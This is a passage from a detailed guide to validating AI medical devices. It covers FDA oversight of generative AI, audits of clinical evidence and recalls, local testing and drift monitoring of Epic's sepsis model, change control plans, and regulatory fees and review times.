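The FDA deliberately left open whether it has the legal authority to do all this. Lenz thinks the testing before sale fits within existing law, but some ideas for oversight after sale may need new powers. Another question in the paper is whether stronger monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have a more basic doubt about whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, and software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself seems to fall under both.

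Covington adds that the FDA hasn't explained how the two axes relate to device classes I to III, or which generative products count as devices. Companies may wait a long time for answers, because the FDA's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, by the time the comment period closed in October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, it argues, two companies could describe similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, which would tempt companies to design products to avoid a category instead of reducing the risk. It would replace tests of general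 "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a product is meant to perform.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that risk depends on the path from the output to a clinical decision, including who checks the output on the way. An app that prepares questions for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that changes a dose tonight. But Bean's results support the FDA's concern about patients, since people using the models did much worse than the models did alone. Testing each patient-facing product with its intended users, and judging its risk by the results, can reconcile the two views.

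Doctors' organisations are more concerned with who is responsible. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. It also firmly distinguishes software as a tool from the practice of medicine, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes its policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The FDA isn't proposing to license anything, but its analogy is close enough to licensing to make that distinction worth defending. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That argument is fair for the software's own answers but less convincing for its performance in a particular clinic, which developers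 can't easily observe without the clinic's help.

### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

The FDA has reviewed at least one product with a language model. According to Innolitics, it cleared software from the company UpDoc through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025. UpDoc's founders had earlier tested a voice assistant that helped people with diabetes adjust their insulin. The clearance covers a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions.

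Innolitics' account appears to conflict with the Congressional Research Service, which found no sign of any authorised generative AI device, and with MedTech Dive, which reported that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics is more specific, giving a date and a submission number, K253281. The other two may be counting only products in which the model itself produces the medical advice.

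UpDoc's design avoids much of the testing problem because the decisions that could do the most harm have right answers that testers can check. If a patient says their blood sugar was "about one-forty this morning", the model has to recognise this as 140, and a fixed rule then determines the next dose. Testers can compare the number the model extracted with the number the patient meant, and they can check every branch of the rule.

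## Judging the evidence behind products already authorised

A hospital buying medical AI usually chooses among products that a regulator has already authorised. It can't rerun the company's tests, so it has to rely on what the company, the regulator and independent researchers have published. For products sold in the United States, two large audits of the FDA's public records show how much evidence a buyer can expect to find.

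### What the FDA's list counts

After its update of 4 September 2026, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, covering decisions up to 29 June. Each entry is one authorisation, so a new version of a product can have a separate entry. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, merged the versions and counted 1,195 separate devices. The FDA granted a record 335 of these authorisations in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026.

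The FDA's list of AI devices is incomplete because the agency finds them mainly by searching its own records for AI-related terms. The list also mixes very different products. About a quarter of the entries are scanners, ultrasound machines and other imaging equipment in which the AI may only remove noise from the picture. Nobody would expect the maker of such a feature to run a trial measuring deaths, so a low share of devices with outcome trials partly reflects the kinds of devices listed.

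### What two audits found

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI devices listed by 31 August 2024. It records whether each device had a clinical performance study and, if so, what kind.

| In the FDA's public documents | Devices |
|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 (55.9%) |
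| of which: design not stated | 259 |
| of which: retrospective, on existing data | 193 |
| of which: prospective, not randomised | 41 |
| of which: randomised | 12 |
| A statement that there was no such study | 218 (24.1%) |
| No information either way | 180 (19.9%) |

Even when a device had a study, detailed results were often unpublished. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 183 had a published sensitivity and 176 had a published specificity. Results by sex were available for 145 and results by age for 117.

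The second audit, which Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues published in August 2026, applied a stricter standard to 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries and looked them up on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for product names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Of these, 12 had results on the registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed paper, and three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome. The paper describes the trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

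The shortage was greatest in radiology, with three registered trials for 1,059 devices. Cardiology had 12 for 126.

### Why the counts differ

Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies among 903 devices, while Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 trials among one and a half times as many devices. Both counts can be right, because appearing in an FDA document was enough for a study to be included in the first, whereas the second included only trials whose registration the researchers could trace.

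Studies on stored scans generally need no registration, so most of the evidence behind these products could not have appeared in the second audit. A company may also have registered a prospective study but left the registration number out of its summary, or registered it in another country or under a name the product no longer has. A summary written at authorisation can't mention a trial that began later. The PubMed search would have found some later trials, but only those whose papers used its search terms. The MASAI breast screening trial, for example, mainly measured interval cancers, an outcome the researchers did not search for.

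The figure of three is therefore a minimum. It excludes any trial that was unregistered or that recorded deaths as a secondary measure. Even ten times that number would be only about 2% of the devices. This audit is good evidence that outcome trials are rare, but it doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices are untested. Windecker and colleagues' audit is the better guide to how many devices have any clinical study, though it didn't assess the quality of those studies or how their researchers decided which patients had the disease.

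In the first audit, 44% of devices had no reported study. This includes the 24% whose documents state that there was none. For the remaining 20%, an outsider can't tell whether a study exists. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper, misreports the audit as finding that 24% of devices had no clinical study and another 44% had studies that were not public.

An audit of a single specialty had a similar result. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% were tested on existing patient data, and 22.8% had no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. A lack of clinical testing was more common among the seven devices that used the "special" 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a company's own device. Skipping a new clinical test may be reasonable for these devices if the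 change is small and the earlier version was well tested.

### Untested, or tested out of sight

Diab and Lotter argue in *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* that critics confuse rigour, which is how thoroughly a company tested its product for the FDA, with transparency, which is how much of that testing the public can see. Auditors can measure transparency directly from public documents, but they can only guess at rigour. Diab and Lotter have developed several FDA-cleared AI devices, and they draw on the FDA's guidelines and on unwritten rules they learned through that work.

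The FDA's reviewers clearly had access to some evidence that isn't public. The 259 studies with no stated design did have one, and the reviewers could ask what it was. The FDA blacked out the accuracy goals in ContaCT's summary, so it knew more than it published. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency has also said that its review of listed devices considers whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use. Both audits allow for this general point, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that oversight was poor.

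The argument is weaker for the 218 devices whose documents state that there was no clinical study. Some of these may have had more testing than that suggests, because companies sometimes describe a test on stored patient scans as "non-clinical". Others, such as software that only sorts a worklist, may not need a clinical study. But if neither exception applies to a product that interprets patients' scans, the problem is a lack of testing, and publishing more wouldn't solve it.

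The argument that products may have favourable unpublished evidence is weakest for patient outcomes. A company whose trial showed that its software saved lives would have a strong reason to advertise the result, so unpublished successes are probably few. Unpublished failures are more likely, and a buyer would want to know about them.

Even where Diab and Lotter are right, a hospital can't choose a product using a file it can't read. In a 510(k) review, the FDA decides whether a product is substantially equivalent to its predicate, but a hospital wants to know how the product will perform on its own patients and scanners. It could learn a good deal about that from the subgroup results in the same file. A hospital also can't check whether a company complies with unwritten rules. The FDA itself doesn't assume that similar products perform alike. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology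 AI from premarket review, partly because performance varies between devices (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Becker's Hospital Review).

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* calls for laws that require companies to publish specific information about their products. In its survey, products with peer-reviewed papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9% for transparency, while those without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Until such laws exist, a hospital can ask to see what a company sent to the FDA. The company can show its copy to a customer, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

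### What recalls add

Raw recall figures suggest that missing validation studies matter in practice. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them several times. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 182 recall events, 79 came within a year of clearance, and 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

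*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined recalls among the 903 devices from the first audit. Companies had recalled 2.6% of those with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those with no information about one. The two recall studies cover largely the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other.

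Hardware could explain much of the difference. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. In an invented example, suppose clinical testing has no effect on recalls, and the recall rate is 12% for products with hardware and 2% for the rest. If half of the products without a reported study contain hardware, but only a tenth of the products with a reported study do, the two groups' recall rates will be 7% and 3%, which is close to the real gap. The first recall study didn't adjust for hardware.

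The link between missing clinical studies and recalls became much less certain in Ren and colleagues' analysis. Products with no information about a clinical study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of products with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. For a typical radiology product with hardware, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, again with wide, overlapping intervals. Their model may also understate a real effect, because it adjusts for problems reported after the product went on sale. If poor testing causes problems that lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor testing.

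A recall is also a rough measure of failure. In the United States, the term covers software fixes and corrected instructions as well as withdrawals, and the fault may have nothing to do with the AI. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first recall study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also sell more devices to more hospitals, so they have more chances to discover a fault.

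The recall studies therefore don't show that a clinical study would have prevented these recalls. For example, a test on stored scans could reveal that software misses small fractures, but not that it loses its connection to the hospital's network. A hospital should still look up a product's recalls before buying it, because this takes a few minutes and gives the hospital something specific to ask about.

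### Reading a public summary: ContaCT

Each submission number on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* links to the record of that authorisation. The number begins with K if the device went through 510(k), DEN for De Novo and P for premarket approval. ContaCT, the stroke alert described earlier, is DEN170073. Its summary is more informative than most because the FDA wrote it. For a 510(k), the company selling the device normally writes the public summary. Ren and colleagues found an FDA decision summary for only 46 of the 903 devices.

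A buyer should first compare the product's intended use with how the hospital plans to use it. ContaCT alerts a specialist to a suspected blockage while a radiologist reads every scan as usual. A hospital that planned to leave overnight scans unread until morning unless the software raised an alert would be outside that use, and the accuracy figures wouldn't show that the plan was safe. The labelling covers only patients older than 22, so a children's hospital could rule the product out at this step.

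A 510(k) summary names the predicate. ContaCT has none because it was the first of its kind. For a later product, the buyer should also read the predicate's summary to check whether the predicate did the same job and how its maker tested it. The predicate's recalls are also worth checking, because FDA rules don't stop a company from using a recalled device as a predicate, as Windecker and colleagues note.

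ContaCT was tested on 300 scans from two US sites. About half showed a blockage, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If a hospital scanned 1,000 people and 100 had a blockage, ContaCT would, at the measured accuracy, find 88 of them and raise about 94 false alerts. Roughly half of its alerts would then be correct, compared with nearly nine in ten in the test. Viz.ai could also leave technically poor scans out of the test, so a hospital with many such scans would probably get worse results.

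The reference standard was the majority verdict of neuroradiologists. This is better than one doctor's opinion and suits a claim about what the scan shows. But experts reading a scan can't correct for anything it doesn't show, as the IDx-DR researchers found when they used better images as the standard.

The results come next, and they mean little without confidence intervals. If a summary gives none, a buyer can estimate them from the number of cases. ContaCT's sensitivity of 87.8% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the software might miss as few as 7 or as many as 17 of every 100 blockages. The FDA blacked out the performance goals, so a reader can't tell by how much ContaCT passed. Some summaries give only an AUC, which is not enough. Windecker and colleagues found devices with a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

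Subgroup results from a study of this size can reveal only large differences. If 40 of the scans with a blockage came from one make of scanner, the sensitivity for that make would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A hospital that uses that make would need to get more data from the company or run its own test.

The buyer should then list what is missing, which for ContaCT includes treatment times, patients' recovery and how specialists respond after weeks of false alerts. The evidence of faster alerts comes from only 44 patients. The summary also describes the 2018 version of the software, and the version on sale today may have a different submission number and different supporting tests.

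European buyers often have less public information about a product. Windecker and colleagues found no public list of AI devices with a CE mark. If a product also has FDA clearance, a European hospital can read the US summary, as long as it checks that the version and intended use are the same.

### Questions for the manufacturer

A public summary rarely settles whether a product suits a particular hospital, but it shows what to ask. For a product that interprets scans, a buyer could put these questions to the company in writing:

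1. Which version would we get, which submission number covers it, and what has changed since the tests?
2. Can we see the full test report, including the pass marks and the date on which you fixed them?
3. Which hospitals and scanners did the test cases come from, and did any of those hospitals also supply development data?
4. How many cases did you exclude or did the software reject, and what is the sensitivity if every rejected patient with the disease counts as a miss?
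5. Who decided which patients had the disease, and had they seen the software's output?
6. What were the results, with confidence intervals, for patients and equipment like ours? At our number of scans and our rate of disease, how many false alerts should we expect each week?
7. Have you tested clinicians using the software, and how did they do on the cases it got wrong?
8. Which trials of this product have you or others registered, under what names and numbers, and which of them stopped early or remain unpublished?
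9. What recalls and serious complaints have there been, and what did you change as a result?
10. If you claim that patients do better, which study compared patients with and without the software?

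## Checking a product at each hospital and after each update

Even complete answers to these questions describe how the product worked in other hospitals, often in an earlier version. The buyer still has to find out whether it works on local patients and keep checking once staff rely on it. A program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, shows why these checks are needed.

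### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

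Much of the gap came from how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined a success. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already started treatment. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of them, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

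Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
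|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four sites, but its accuracy still varied between them. One likely reason is that sepsis is easier to predict in people who arrive with an infection than in people who develop one after days in hospital. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complex patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of cases.

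Hospital routine also affects how well the model works. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model found 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

Signs of sepsis can differ even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Different numbers of patients in the two departments may explain some of that gap.

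In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Each hospital that retrains the second version ends up with a slightly different model, so nobody else can have tested the exact model it will use.

### A local acceptance test

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, tested the second version before considering it for use. The study by Dutta and colleagues covers most of what a local acceptance test needs.

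The first step is to check whether the hospital's planned use matches the product's intended use. This test covered adults and left out emergency visits that led straight to the maternity ward, so a hospital that wanted alerts for women in labour would need other evidence.

The group then ran the model silently from 17 March to 31 August 2024. The model scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes. The final analysis covered 198,494 visits and stays.

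Next, the hospital compares the scores with a reference standard. Sepsis has several definitions, and the hospital should choose one before seeing the results. In one study, there were 5,832 cases under the definition common in research, and the AUC was 0.89. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. Under a third, used for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85. The researchers also reviewed 35 patient records to check that their computer queries applied the definitions correctly.

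The hospital can then choose a threshold that its staff can cope with. The table gives the study's results, under the research definition, as daily averages for the nine hospitals combined. About 35 patients a day had sepsis.

| Alert threshold | Patients flagged per day | Sepsis cases found per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 9 | 250 | 29 | 222 |
| Higher score that finds 60% of cases | 104 | 21 | 83 |

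The lower threshold produces about eight false alarms for each case it finds. Compared with the higher threshold, it finds only eight more cases a day and adds 139 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess a flagged patient, the lower threshold requires 42 hours of nursing time a day and the higher one 17. The hospitals would have to decide whether those 25 extra hours could do more good elsewhere.

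The usefulness of sepsis warnings depends on how much they add to what doctors already know. At a threshold of 9, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before that order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

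The table counts each patient once, but software that recalculates a score every 15 minutes can raise many alerts for the same person. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate such models only by patient. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues also evaluated each prediction separately and found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

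Subgroup results can show where to use the product. The model's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours at Mass General Brigham was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so the hospital group could reasonably start with emergency departments. Across racial and ethnic groups, the AUC for a whole visit or stay ranged only from 0.88 to 0.92. The two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them, too few for a precise result.

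Before seeing the results, the hospital should also write down which results would lead it to accept, restrict or reject the product. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a strict rule. Diagnoses from the study's software could skip a clinician's review only if the lower confidence limit for their accuracy was at least 95%. The software met this standard for a set of common acute conditions but not for cases from many specialties or for records without scan results, so clinicians would review every case of those two kinds.

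The hospital also needs stopping rules after launch. It might suspend the alerts if their number doubles for three days running, or if a review finds that staff delayed treatment because no alert had appeared. Someone must have the authority to switch the product off at any hour, preferably a senior clinician who had no part in buying it. A committee can decide whether to switch it back on.

### Telling drift from chance

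The University of Michigan had to stop its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, when Covid-19 patients were filling the hospital and nurses reported that the first version of the model was raising too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that alerts also increased at other hospitals. Between three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

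This looks like drift, a change in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters a product's performance over time. But the researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and flagging more of them may have been correct.

Hospitals often have to act on this kind of incomplete evidence because they learn the true outcomes late. Confirming sepsis can take days, and a cancer that software missed may not appear for years. In the meantime, a hospital can track how many patients get no score, which inputs are missing, how the scores are distributed, how many patients the software flags and how often staff respond. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the scores may change suddenly. When these measures change, someone has to check whether accuracy has changed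 too, but accuracy can also change while the number of alerts stays steady.

Some of the daily variation in how many patients the software flags is due to chance. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients and the software normally flags 9% of them, or 45 a day. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.09 × 0.91), or 6.4. If the hospital investigates only counts more than three standard deviations from normal, it will investigate a day with 105 flags (21%) but not one with 55. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once a year, but if the hospital tracks 20 measures this way, it will get a false signal every two or three weeks. Because many patients stay for several days, daily counts are less independent than the formula assumes, so limits based on the hospital's own past variation are safer.

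A fall in accuracy is harder to detect because detection depends on the small number of patients who have the condition. If a hospital has 30 sepsis cases a month and the software normally finds 60% of them, it will find 18 in an average month, but anything from 13 to 23 is unremarkable. If sensitivity drops to 50%, the software will find about 15 a month, which looks normal each time. A cumulative chart adds up the monthly shortfalls. After six months, the software has found 18 fewer cases than expected, more than chance would easily explain. Mass General Brigham checked accuracy every week and found no drift, but it had about 240 cases a week.

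### How treatment hides the software's mistakes

Once staff respond to alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. The research definition of sepsis requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which software identifies from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients get an alert and 15 of them have sepsis. The alerts lead staff to order cultures and antibiotics for 20 of the other 85, and 8 of those 20 have signs of organ failure for some other reason. The records now show 23 cases of sepsis, so the positive predictive value appears to be 23% instead of 15%.

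Missed cases can also disappear from the records, like the overlooked collapsed lungs in the earlier example. If a patient gets no alert and nobody orders cultures or antibiotics, that patient doesn't meet the definition of sepsis. Early treatment can instead make a correct alert look false, as in silent trials. A hospital therefore can't assume that these errors cancel out, or know whether they make the product look better or worse overall.

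The four-system study had this problem, because staff were already responding to the new model's alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy and say there is no standard solution. They were somewhat reassured that the hospitals recorded no more sepsis than before the change. A hospital can check further with the blinded review of randomly chosen cases described earlier. It can also run a new version silently while the old one still raises alerts, although those alerts will still affect patients' treatment.

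The FDA has not settled how companies and hospitals should do these checks. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked for methods already used at scale in clinical care. Its questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, how users affect performance over time, and barriers such as privacy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request proposed no new rules, and in its 2026 paper on generative AI the agency was still asking how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter.

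### Predetermined change control plans

Monitoring is of little use if the company can't fix the problems it finds. In the United States, a company normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and it records smaller changes in its own quality files. Under the predetermined change control plans mentioned earlier, a company can make certain larger changes without a new authorisation, because the FDA authorises the plan along with the device. Innolitics compares this to writing software tests before the code, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

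Under the FDA's August 2025 guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes each planned change and states whether every hospital will get the same update. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test the software, release the update and inform users. In the third, the company assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

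A plan can cover specific changes that the company knows how to test, such as retraining to improve accuracy or adding another make of scanner. A promise to improve the software over time would be too vague. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for a stroke alert couldn't include turning it into software that diagnoses strokes. The company has to go back to the FDA for any significant change outside the plan or to the plan itself. Releasing the update without doing so breaks device law.

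Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray software described earlier has a plan that lets it retrain the software to read images from a new make of X-ray machine. Under the plan, the retrained version must pass every part of a test on 400 new patients with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lower confidence limit above 85% | 368 of 400 (92.0%; limit 89.3%) | Yes |
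| Specificity | Lower confidence limit above 87% | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%; limit 88.7%) | Yes |
| Change in sensitivity from the current version | Lower confidence limit above −3 points | +2.0 points (limit −0.8) | Yes |
| Sensitivity on the new make of machine | At least 85% | 94 of 100 (94%) | Yes |
| Sensitivity on older make A | At least 85% | 224 of 240 (93.3%) | Yes |
| Sensitivity on older make B | At least 85% | 50 of 60 (83.3%) | No |

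The update is better overall and does well on the new machines, but the company can't release it under the plan. Hospitals with make B might otherwise get a worse product without knowing it. The failure could also be bad luck. Software that truly found 90% of cases on make B would fail this part about once in 14 tests. The company can't lower the pass mark now or quietly drop make B from the test. It can retrain the program and test it again on fresh cases, or apply to the FDA for authorisation of a version that excludes make B. Planning for more than 60 patients from that make would have been wiser.

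A hospital should still check an update that passes. It can keep a few hundred of its own past cases with confirmed diagnoses, run both versions on them and compare the results before switching. It also needs to reset the threshold, because the same score may mean something different in the new version. Many hospitals used a threshold of 6 with the first Epic model. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 on the second version flagged 21% of patients, so a threshold of 6 would have flagged more.

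### When another company changes the model

Some device makers build their products on another company's foundation model, such as a large language model accessed over the internet. The supplier can change the model, or the filters that determine which questions it refuses, without asking the device maker. A chatbot that used to send people with chest pain to hospital might then become more hesitant to do so. According to Covington (2026), the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and has asked which contracts and technical controls would help makers detect such changes.

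One control is version pinning, in which the device maker's software always requests a specific dated version of the model instead of the latest one. This gives the maker time to test a new version before moving to it. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so pinning only delays the move. Hall Render advises companies to check whether their contracts cover control of versions, notice of updates, the right to audit and a plan for incidents.

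Makers can also repeat their benchmark tests on a schedule. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether running a test every night would be enough to catch a supplier's unannounced change. Suppose a product answers 500 fixed test questions each night and normally gets 25 wrong. By the same reasoning as for the sepsis alerts, 40 or more wrong answers in a night would call for an investigation. But if ten of the questions concern emergencies and the product starts failing all ten, the total rises only to 35, which is too low to prompt an investigation. The maker therefore needs a separate alarm for questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous. It also needs to add new questions, because a fixed set can't reveal problems it doesn't test for.

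A change control plan fits this situation poorly, since the device maker can't describe a model its supplier hasn't built yet. The plan could instead list the tests any new version must pass, if the FDA were willing to authorise a change whose details nobody knows. Lenz identifies a related gap in the FDA's quality rules. They require new verification when a company changes its design, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering several options, from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change. Published research offers limited help, since Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of 262 papers on validating AI agents focused on whether a system remains valid over time.

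The FDA has also suggested a voluntary, confidential filing called a Foundation Model Device Master File. The supplier of a foundation model would tell the FDA about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures, for example, and would commit to announcing updates. With the supplier's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its confidential contents. Morrison Foerster (2026) compares this to a practice in drug regulation, in which the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug companies that use it.

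The comparison is weak because a capsule maker depends on drug companies for business, while medical devices are a small market for most suppliers of foundation models. Innolitics reports that the FDA mentions these suppliers' "limited incentive to disclose". Hospitals also wouldn't be able to read a supplier's filing, and the filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. A hospital's contract for such a product should therefore require the device maker to say which model version it uses, give notice before changing it, and share its test results for the new version.

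## What validation costs in time and money

A company's validation costs depend mostly on whether stored cases are enough or it has to recruit patients. Hospitals then pay for their own tests and for monitoring. Regulators publish their fees, but companies rarely publish what their studies cost, so any estimate of the total rests partly on assumptions.

### What the FDA charges

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page sets these fees for applications between 1 October 2026 and 30 September 2027:

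| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Companies also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment. A special 510(k), the shorter route for changes to a company's own device, carries the same fee as any other 510(k). A company can avoid paying again for an update that its predetermined change control plan covers.

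The 510(k) fee rose by 10% in a year and the registration fee by 21%. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* summarises a draft agreement under which application fees should fall from October 2027. The agreement would also introduce a $2,000 charge for some pre-submission requests, and the FDA would deduct this charge from the later application fee.

Paying the fee doesn't guarantee an authorisation. According to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), the agency cleared 2,886 (83%) of the 3,462 510(k)s from fiscal year 2024 that it accepted for review. Of that year's 72 De Novo requests, which are for new kinds of device, it granted 29 (40%) and declined 18, and the companies withdrew or abandoned the other 25. The De Novo fee is nearly seven times the 510(k) fee, and the success rate was about half as high.

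### How long the FDA takes

Review time includes the days a company spends answering the FDA's questions. For 510(k)s from fiscal year 2025, the FDA's radiology office took an average of 150 days to reach a decision, 78 of them with the agency and 72 with the company. De Novo requests to all offices averaged 278 days, 132 with the agency and 146 with the company. That average will rise, because 12 of the 62 requests were still pending at the end of June 2026. The 510(k) average for fiscal year 2026 is only 87 days so far, which is misleading because the FDA had decided fewer than half of the applications, and the quick ones finish first.

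The FDA takes about as long to review AI products as other devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found a median of 151 days for AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024, and 372 days for the nine authorized through De Novo. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reported a median of 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k)s and 29 days for Special 510(k)s. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found that 24% of AI clearances in 2025 took under 90 days and 22% took over 200.

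Premarket approval is slower and less predictable. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that approval took an average of nearly 599 days in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 the year before, although a few outliers account for much of the rise.

### What European certification adds

All 51 notified bodies designated at the time took part in the *Notified Bodies NB survey* (2025), conducted for the European Commission. Of these, 60% said they took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to issue a certificate covering both the quality system and the product, and 29% said 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. On average, the manufacturer accounted for 58% of that time and the notified body for 42%.
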